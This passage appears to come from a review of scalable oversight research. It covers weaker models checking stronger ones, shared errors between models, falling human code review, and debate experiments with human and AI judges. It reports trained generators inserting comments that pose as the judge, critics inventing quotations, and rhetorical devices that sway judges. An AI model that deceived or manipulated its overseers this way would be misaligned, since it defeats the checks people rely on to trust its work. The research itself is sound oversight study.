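With a general gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | Final system also leads by 400 in the game | Final system and first overseer are level in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

If the final system leads by 400 points in the game, and two models of equal general ability would be evenly matched, splitting the gap into two equal steps raises the chance of success at each step from 9.1% to 24% but lowers the chance of succeeding at both to 5.8%. Adding more steps brings each contest closer to even odds but never past them, so the overall chance of success keeps falling.

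An overseer would have a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, but here it is only level with a more capable system. With two steps, the overseer leads by 200 points at each step and wins each one 76% of the time, so it wins both 57.7% of the time. With four steps, it wins each one 85% of the time, but the extra chances to fail offset most of the gain.

Extra steps therefore help only when the game gives the overseer more than a slight advantage. With these slopes and this gap, a second step helps only if the overseer would lead a system of equal general ability by more than about 174 points. The researchers simulated single steps, not whole chains, and caution that real steps may depend on one another in ways that reduce or worsen errors.

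### Smaller checkers that do well

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an evaluator need not always be more capable than the model it checks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then measured how low a probability a second model gave to the words of that answer. The second model did not have to write a critique or solve the problem itself.

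On multiple-choice knowledge questions, this measure would rank a wrong answer as more surprising than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty. One of the best results, 90%, came from Qwen 7B checking OLMo 7B, a model of the same size from a different family. The size of the capability gap was almost uncorrelated with how well the checks worked (correlation of 0.11). The researchers suggest that differences in how the models were built matter more than whether one is stronger.

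This result is encouraging for low-cost monitoring, but it is weaker evidence about overseeing a more capable system. With about 15 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. When the two models differed in size, the larger one checked the smaller, whereas the main concern is about weaker models checking stronger ones. Models of the same size also sometimes differed in ability, with Qwen answering 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 56%. A stronger checker did help when models had to recall facts without multiple-choice options.

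In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models a harder task: judging AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs. With correct and flawed proofs weighted equally, the weakest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, averaged 76.6% accuracy and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 87.7%. The weaker judge's error rate was almost twice as high, though the gap in accuracy is small compared with the difference in model size.

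The smaller models accepted flawed proofs, the more dangerous mistake, an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did. The two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. The smaller models sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and endorsed it. In other cases they supplied a missing argument themselves and overlooked that the proof lacked it.

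Naik and colleagues made use of the second habit by asking the judge to repair the proof, then mark it wrong if the repair was substantial. They combined this kind of prompt with others to form a panel of 12 judgements by the same model, and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models. Smaller models can evidently detect more errors than they do with an ordinary prompt. But the researchers used expert-graded proofs to find the prompts and the voting threshold, and nobody trained a policy to get past the panel.

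### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker is useful only if it is right when the other model is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this becomes less likely as models improve. They could not simply count how often two models agreed, because accurate models agree more often by giving the same correct answers. Their measure instead compares the agreement between two models with what chance would produce:

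similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about one error and would be both right or both wrong on 82 questions. If they actually share six errors, they are both right or both wrong on 92, and their similarity is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. The full measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident the models are.

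The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to explain this, because similarity was only slightly higher on them. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

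The trend comes from multiple-choice tests, and it is a correlation. Its practical effect is also hard to predict, because improving models make fewer errors at the same time as their errors become more alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, take the trend from earlier work and calculate how much shared error to expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

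p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both accept 7.2% of false claims. If better models each accept only 10% but the correlation rises to 0.5, both accept 5.5%. The better pair lets fewer errors through, but the second model catches only 45% of the first one's errors, down from 64%. A developer who still relied on the 64% figure would overestimate how many errors the check catches.

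The same formula shows that developers gain a limited amount by choosing a checker from a different family. Across 15 models, doing so reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activations. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to just 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the researchers read the activations another way. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. This qualifies Gorbett and Jana's hopeful result, because a checker from another family helps little if it is also less accurate.

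Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. They gave models opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both label both claims true, they share at least one error. In some settings, up to 37% of the claims that both models labeled true were false, and this test alone could establish an error rate of at least 11%. The test cannot detect errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a well-trained model is more likely to fail in that way.

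### More work than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting them. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

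The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. People still reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99 for every 100 changes submitted at the start.

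Human review also declined in the public code of 224 organisations examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). People typically reviewed a smaller share of changes made with AI than of other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the rest. Since comments on both kinds of change fell so far, reviewers were probably not just paying less attention to AI's work. Similarly, He and colleagues found that people were about as likely to review a change labelled as AI-written as any other, after controlling for the change's author, month and size.

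The share of changes that undid earlier ones, known as reverts, declined slightly across the company. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but output rose faster, by a factor of 1.8. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden surge in serious faults, and against the simplest prediction that doubling output must overwhelm oversight.

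But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault and developers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 1%, and another 1% of changes have an undetected fault. If faults double to 4% and developers find and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an undetected fault has tripled to 3%. The revert rate also leaves out faults that developers patch without undoing the change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages and say they cannot rule out a loss of quality. Checking a random sample of accepted changes would help, but it would take more of the reviewers' already limited time.

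## Whether debate helps human judges find the truth

Debate could let reviewers who cannot read everything a model produces judge a short dispute about the part most likely to be wrong. Irving and colleagues based debate on the premise that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. They said that whether people are good enough judges for this to work is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested it on reading questions, claims about COVID-19, new technologies and detective stories.

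### The procedure and its comparison

In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather. A complete comparison would branch into a huge number of such points, but each debater has an incentive to raise the point that damages the opponent most, so a single line of argument can take the place of the full comparison.

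In this design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage because neither debater has to argue for a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one instead, so that they can measure how often the judge chooses correctly.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the same position. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A capable model that chose its own answer would be wrong less often, so these experiments probably underestimate how often its users would reach the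 right answer. But they do show how often judges accept a wrong answer when they hear only the case for it, and accepting wrong answers is the mistake that does the most harm in training.

### Early tests on reading questions

Irving and colleagues tried a game in which two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the picture, and each debater could reveal one pixel. The researchers found it "extremely difficult to lie", but they did not run a formal experiment.

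The first careful tests were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used long passages from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues later used for their reading task. Professional writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and chose supporting extracts from the passage. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the passage to pick one of two answers. They did best when also shown the extracts without the arguments, and worst with the passage alone. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

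*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of rebuttals, because the writers in the earlier experiment had not been able to respond to each other. The researchers also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the passage and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The differences were not statistically significant, and they almost disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor arguments are not an obvious explanation for the result.

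Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first clearly positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters could read the passage but their judges could not. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants (p = 0.04). With AI systems, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. The AI debaters of the time were poor at answering their opponents' points, and judges found it easier to spot the truth when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer. Even in the human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

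AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), published a few months later. Judges again could not see the passage. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after reading debates between AI systems, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

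### What the hidden passage contributes

The size of these gains depends heavily on how well judges could do without a debate. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a few minutes of reading, which already gave about 75% accuracy. Khan and colleagues compared it with near-guesswork. Someone who has not seen a story will benefit from almost any true information about it, even if debate is a poor way to weigh arguments. Still, the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues found with debate is well above 75%, so debate may do more than replace a few minutes of reading, although the two studies used different judges and questions.

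Hiding the passage from the judge also favours honest debaters when the judge can be sure quotations are real. If a dishonest debater quotes selectively, the opponent can quote the next sentence. Irving and colleagues expected debaters to reveal small parts of material too large for the judge to read, and warned that this works only if debaters cannot fake what they reveal. The judge is in much the same position as someone reviewing a program with a million lines of code, so the set-up is realistic for oversight problems caused by length.

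Hiding information from the judge is a less realistic way to study problems caused by difficulty. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that this is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability. A knowledgeable judge with every relevant document can still fall for a false argument that is too sophisticated for them to follow. Exact quotations would not help much in that case, because the dispute is about what follows from them.

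### Why persuasive debaters might help

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In the experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, persuasive models moved people towards false beliefs, but those models had no opponent, which may explain the apparent conflict.

Suppose a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy is then

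½ × R + ½ × (1 − W),

where R is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and W is the false positive rate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If the assignments were evenly split, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of the right answers. A more persuasive consultant would raise both rates, but R can rise by only 12 percentage points and W by 60. If R rose to 94% and W to 60%, accuracy would fall to 67%. Zhang and colleagues also note that many of the judges' errors in these consultations arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when an opponent can bring it up.

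When debaters become more skilled, both sides become more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between them. Suppose the honest case is worth 1 point to the judge and the dishonest case half a point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge chooses the honest side 62% of the time. If greater skill doubles the strength of both cases, the difference grows to 1 point and the honest side wins 73% of the time. If skill instead adds the same amount to both, accuracy does not change, and if it helps the dishonest side more, accuracy falls. The result from Khan and colleagues therefore suggests that skill helped the honest side more on their task. Quotations from the passage may partly explain this, because a skilled debater can find better ones only if they exist.

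### Claims on which judges already have opinions

Few people have strong views about the plot of a story they have not read, so in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19 instead. They recruited people who either accepted the scientific consensus or were sceptical of it, and analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

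Both mainstream and sceptical judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the benefit was greater for mainstream judges, who already accepted the consensus. Mainstream judges who started and stayed wrong gained about twice as much confidence from consultancy as from debate (20.0% compared with 9.9%). Sceptical judges changed their minds in similar ways under both procedures. Debate therefore helped least where judges' prior beliefs were most likely to cause errors, although it did make sceptical judges more confident in correct views they already held.

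### Correcting a mistaken belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people were likely to have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. The five experiments had 507 participants, who each completed one session. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

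One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned these flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the flights were not viable. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft will prefer the false statement.

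The researchers wrote every false statement to fit a mistaken general belief of this kind and aimed for a sample in which about half the participants held that belief.

| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% |
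| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028), but consultancy produced no detectable change. When the final question was about a related point instead of the one debated, accuracy was similar but not significantly better than chance.

The low starting point was largely a result of the design. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people without the mistaken general belief and from 20% to 44% among people who held it, so the second group still did worse than chance after the debate. The final figure of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) is modest for a choice between two statements. Its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so it is compatible with guessing.

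The pattern of changes suggests that the judges in debate were doing more than guessing again. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) changed to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) changed to the wrong one. Random second guesses would have produced similar rates in both directions, though they would still have tended to improve the group's accuracy because it started below 50%. In consultancy the rates were similar, with 41% of the wrong judges and 44% of the right ones changing sides, as one would expect if people tended to follow whichever answer the consultant defended. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

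The direct comparison between debate and consultancy provides weaker evidence. Final accuracy was about nine percentage points higher after debate, but the standard error of that difference is nearly eight points. It would take a larger study to establish that people answer this kind of question more accurately after debate than after consultancy.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges, with mixed results. The larger models started at 85% to 93% accuracy, probably because they already knew most of the facts. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

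To leave more room for improvement, the researchers then told the models to adopt either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy barely changed, because it rose slightly when the model started from a true belief and fell slightly when it started from a false one. A model told to hold a belief may keep it because it was instructed to, so these results are hard to compare with those of people who really were mistaken.

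Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must abandon a belief. This would explain why Khan and colleagues saw large gains for AI judges that had not read the passage. It would also mean that human judges gained partly because they were unfamiliar with the subjects, which the researchers had chosen for that reason.

### Rhetorical devices in a debate

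The debaters in that experiment had to argue persuasively, but nobody designed their arguments to exploit particular weaknesses in the judges. Liu and colleagues designed arguments to do this in debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Neither was allowed to invent facts. The judges read the debate but not the story.

The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices. The rewritten version organised its case around facts stated at the start (anchoring), argued the same case at greater length, used professional-sounding jargon, or relied on a logical fallacy. They used the device for the side accusing the culprit in some debates and for the other side in others, which separates the effect of the device from the strength of the case. Each of the 369 people in the analysis judged one debate.

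The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the fitted model, the first speaker won 69% of verdicts when using a device and 52% when the opponent used one, and the 8.6 points are half that gap. Estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant alone. The study therefore shows that the devices had an effect as a group, but not which ones work.

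Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the side using the device and none changed the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the jargon or expose the fallacy. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure what happens when a debater occasionally uses such a device. The selection is a more realistic model of training, because training would also reinforce whatever swayed an AI reward model. It is worrying that devices selected for their effect on AI judges also worked on people.

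Recognising a device seemed to help people resist it. The 30% of judges who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no more accurate at identifying the culprit. Nearly half of the people who read an unaltered debate reported some bias, so a general warning about rhetoric might make judges suspicious of honest arguments too.

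Speaking order appeared to matter even more than the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order never changed within a story. The true accusation came first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also arise because the stories where it came second were harder. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders.

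One of the stories shows how a judge can follow a debate and still choose the wrong side. A diamond necklace disappeared at a party. The culprit wore pointed heels, which leave marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect wore a suit with unusually large pockets. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence such as the heel marks, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 reasoned that the man with the pockets had the opportunity to hide the necklace. Both clues were true, so judges could not settle the matter by catching a lie and had to decide which clue was more important.

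### Average accuracy and exploitability

The two studies from 2026 are compatible, because debate can make judges more accurate on average and still leave them open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues asked whether people are right more often after reading a debate, while Liu and colleagues asked whether a debater can gain votes in ways unrelated to being right.

Liu and colleagues' results on average accuracy are not encouraging either. In the debates without any added device, judges chose the culprit about 51% of the time. But this does not show that debate failed to help, because the researchers did not measure judges' accuracy without a debate. They also made the rival suspect in each story the innocent person whom readers most often thought guilty, so judges' accuracy before the debate might have been well below 50%.

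For a sense of scale, if only the dishonest side had gained 8.6 points in Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy after debate would have been 49% instead of 57.6%. The tasks are too different for this to be a prediction. Honest debaters can also use these devices, and the effects might cancel out if both sides used them equally well, but judges would still be rewarding jargon and length as well as evidence.

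Which measure matters more depends on how developers use the verdicts. If a person consults a debate once to make a decision, average accuracy is a reasonable guide to its value. Exploitability matters more when the verdicts become a training reward, because training reinforces whatever wins. Neither study trained its debaters on the judges' verdicts, so neither shows how quickly a debater would learn to exploit these weaknesses or whether its opponent would learn to counter them.

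### Juries instead of single judges

Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges or giving better judges more weight. Voudouris, Witte and Akata have since argued in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Suppose each judge has a blind spot covering 10% of the claims a debater could make, and a dishonest debater can choose among 20 claims. With one judge, the chance that at least one of the 20 claims falls in the blind spot is 88%. With three judges whose blind spots are unrelated, each claim has only a 2.8% chance of fooling a majority, and the debater's chance of having at least one such claim falls to 43%. With nine such judges, that chance is about 2%. But if all the judges have the same blind spot, it stays at 88% for a jury of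 any size.

Carro and colleagues provide some of the first human evidence on juries in AI debate. They formed the juries afterwards, by grouping existing judgements into 72 sets of three people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in the human experiments. Both gains were statistically significant, but after the debate the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

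Voting can help only if the typical judge is better than chance. If three people each have an independent probability p of being right, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, close to the results after debate. The single judges in the debate experiment started at 41.3%. At that accuracy, the majority vote is right 37.1% of the time, so a vote before the debate would have lowered accuracy.

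Voting could also strengthen the effect of rhetorical devices. In Liu and colleagues' fitted model, one person chose the first speaker 69% of the time when that speaker used a device and 52% when the opponent did. If three people voted independently at those rates, the majority would choose the first speaker about 78% and 53% of the time, widening the gap from 17 points to about 25. A jury protects against a device only if most of its members can resist it, so the case for juries depends on diversity as well as size.

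Weighting votes by confidence is risky for a similar reason. Confidence was a useful signal in Carro and colleagues' debates, where accuracy was 61% among all the judges in that analysis but 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. But in Liu and colleagues' study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the debater who had used a rhetorical device. Counting confident votes more heavily could therefore give the most influence to the people rhetoric had persuaded.

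Discussion did not measurably improve on independent votes. In Carro and colleagues' human groups, accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it for three to ten minutes, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Discussion can also make panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-member panels of identical models that did not have to agree, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time.

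Seven-member panels drawn from several models, each with a different persona, improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. The researchers changed both the models and the personas, so they cannot tell which kind of diversity helped. Seven judges were no more accurate than three in any comparison, which fits the idea that extra judges add little when they share the same errors.

All these juries judged debates in which the researchers had fixed both statements in advance. Carro and colleagues point out that this measures average-case performance, whereas the proposal concerns a debater who looks for the claim most likely to fool the jury. Liu and colleagues planned for five people to judge each rewritten debate, so grouping their verdicts could give a rough first answer to whether juries resist rhetorical devices. A stronger test would train the debaters against the jury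 and then check whether jurors still make different mistakes from one another.

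## Whether debate gives a reliable training signal when the judge is a weaker model

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers use an AI judge, usually one weaker than the debaters, to stand in for a person overseeing a more capable system. Training on the judge's verdicts is a harder test than having someone read a finished debate, because both debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses.

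### Judges that train nobody

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported the broadest early test, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the researchers considered consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

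Debate did less well when compared with a judge answering alone. When only the debaters had the source text, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did even better when they could read the text themselves. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly. The weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate than without it.

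The researchers also looked at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen, as a policy in training does. On text questions without a source, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed with it would have been right just as often, but its verdicts would have been useless for training because they wouldn't have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The actual judges' verdicts were nearly as uninformative, since they accepted wrong choices about as often as right ones. When an opponent argued back, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

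Jiang and colleagues found that debate worked even less well on expert-level questions. When two strong models disagreed and one of them was right, weaker judges picked the right answer 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, about the rate expected by chance. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models instead worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. But this alternative depends on both models following the instruction to seek the truth, and training them on a judge's approval could make them less likely to do so.

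### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps a weaker judge. A proposer wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Both models chose which position to argue.

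The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score falls when the judge gives that verdict to an answer that doesn't deserve it or withholds it from one that does, so a judge cannot do well by always agreeing. The researchers also read samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

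| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
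| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the false negative rate roughly unchanged. The size of the improvement depended partly on the prompt. A simpler prompt halved the first Qwen pairing's gain to 7.3 points.

In all three of those pairings, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Because these two differences appeared together, the five pairings cannot show which matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

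In the successful pairings, nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique, and adding rounds of rebuttal left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judge's score also ended up within three points of the critic's own, so the critic's skill seems to roughly limit how much the judge can improve. A judge that follows a good critic this closely could be misled if training rewards the critic for winning, whether or not its objections are sound.

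### Training a generator and a critic together

Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant improvement, on reading comprehension questions. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the study could show that judges became more accurate but not that a model learned to give better answers.

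The experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 tested exactly that. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze so that it could not adapt during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Each debate went as follows:

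1. The policy, acting as the generator, reasoned in private and then wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The same policy, now acting as the critic, read the solution and wrote a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was right. It did this eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts became the generator's reward, r.
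4. The critic received 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

This reward is constant-sum, meaning the two sides' rewards always add up to one, so each side can gain only at the other's expense. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third version replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer against the known one, which gave a rough upper limit on what the other two could achieve. In the baseline and the debates, the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

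They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. In the worked example at the start, the raters' MCC would have fallen from 0.46 before training to 0.27 after it, even though their approval of correct answers did not change.

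| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable as the generator learned to exploit it. The generator inserted comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, the generator did not learn to pose as the judge or a critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

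Debate recovered about 45% of the difference in peak accuracy between the baseline and the answer checker, but that gain was only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the accuracy that lasts as training continues more important than the peak, because a developer without known answers could not tell when the baseline had peaked and would probably train past that point.

To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The generator was therefore under less optimisation pressure at each step, which may explain some of the judge's apparent robustness. Slower training less obviously explains the higher peak.

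Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then helped more, and giving the generator a rebuttal helped further, raising accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals, but they were labelling finished answers, and their successful judges were already checking the critic's claims.

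### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic was less honest than these results might suggest. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it rarely did so late in training because it was rewarded only for rejections. It found real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and, with the weakened judge, invented quotations from the solution. Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, which Kenton and colleagues report made the generator's accuracy collapse.

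They are fairly unconcerned about dishonest critics, because they would discard the critique after training and deploy only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who should make the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. But the word limit that keeps a critic from overwhelming the judge may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

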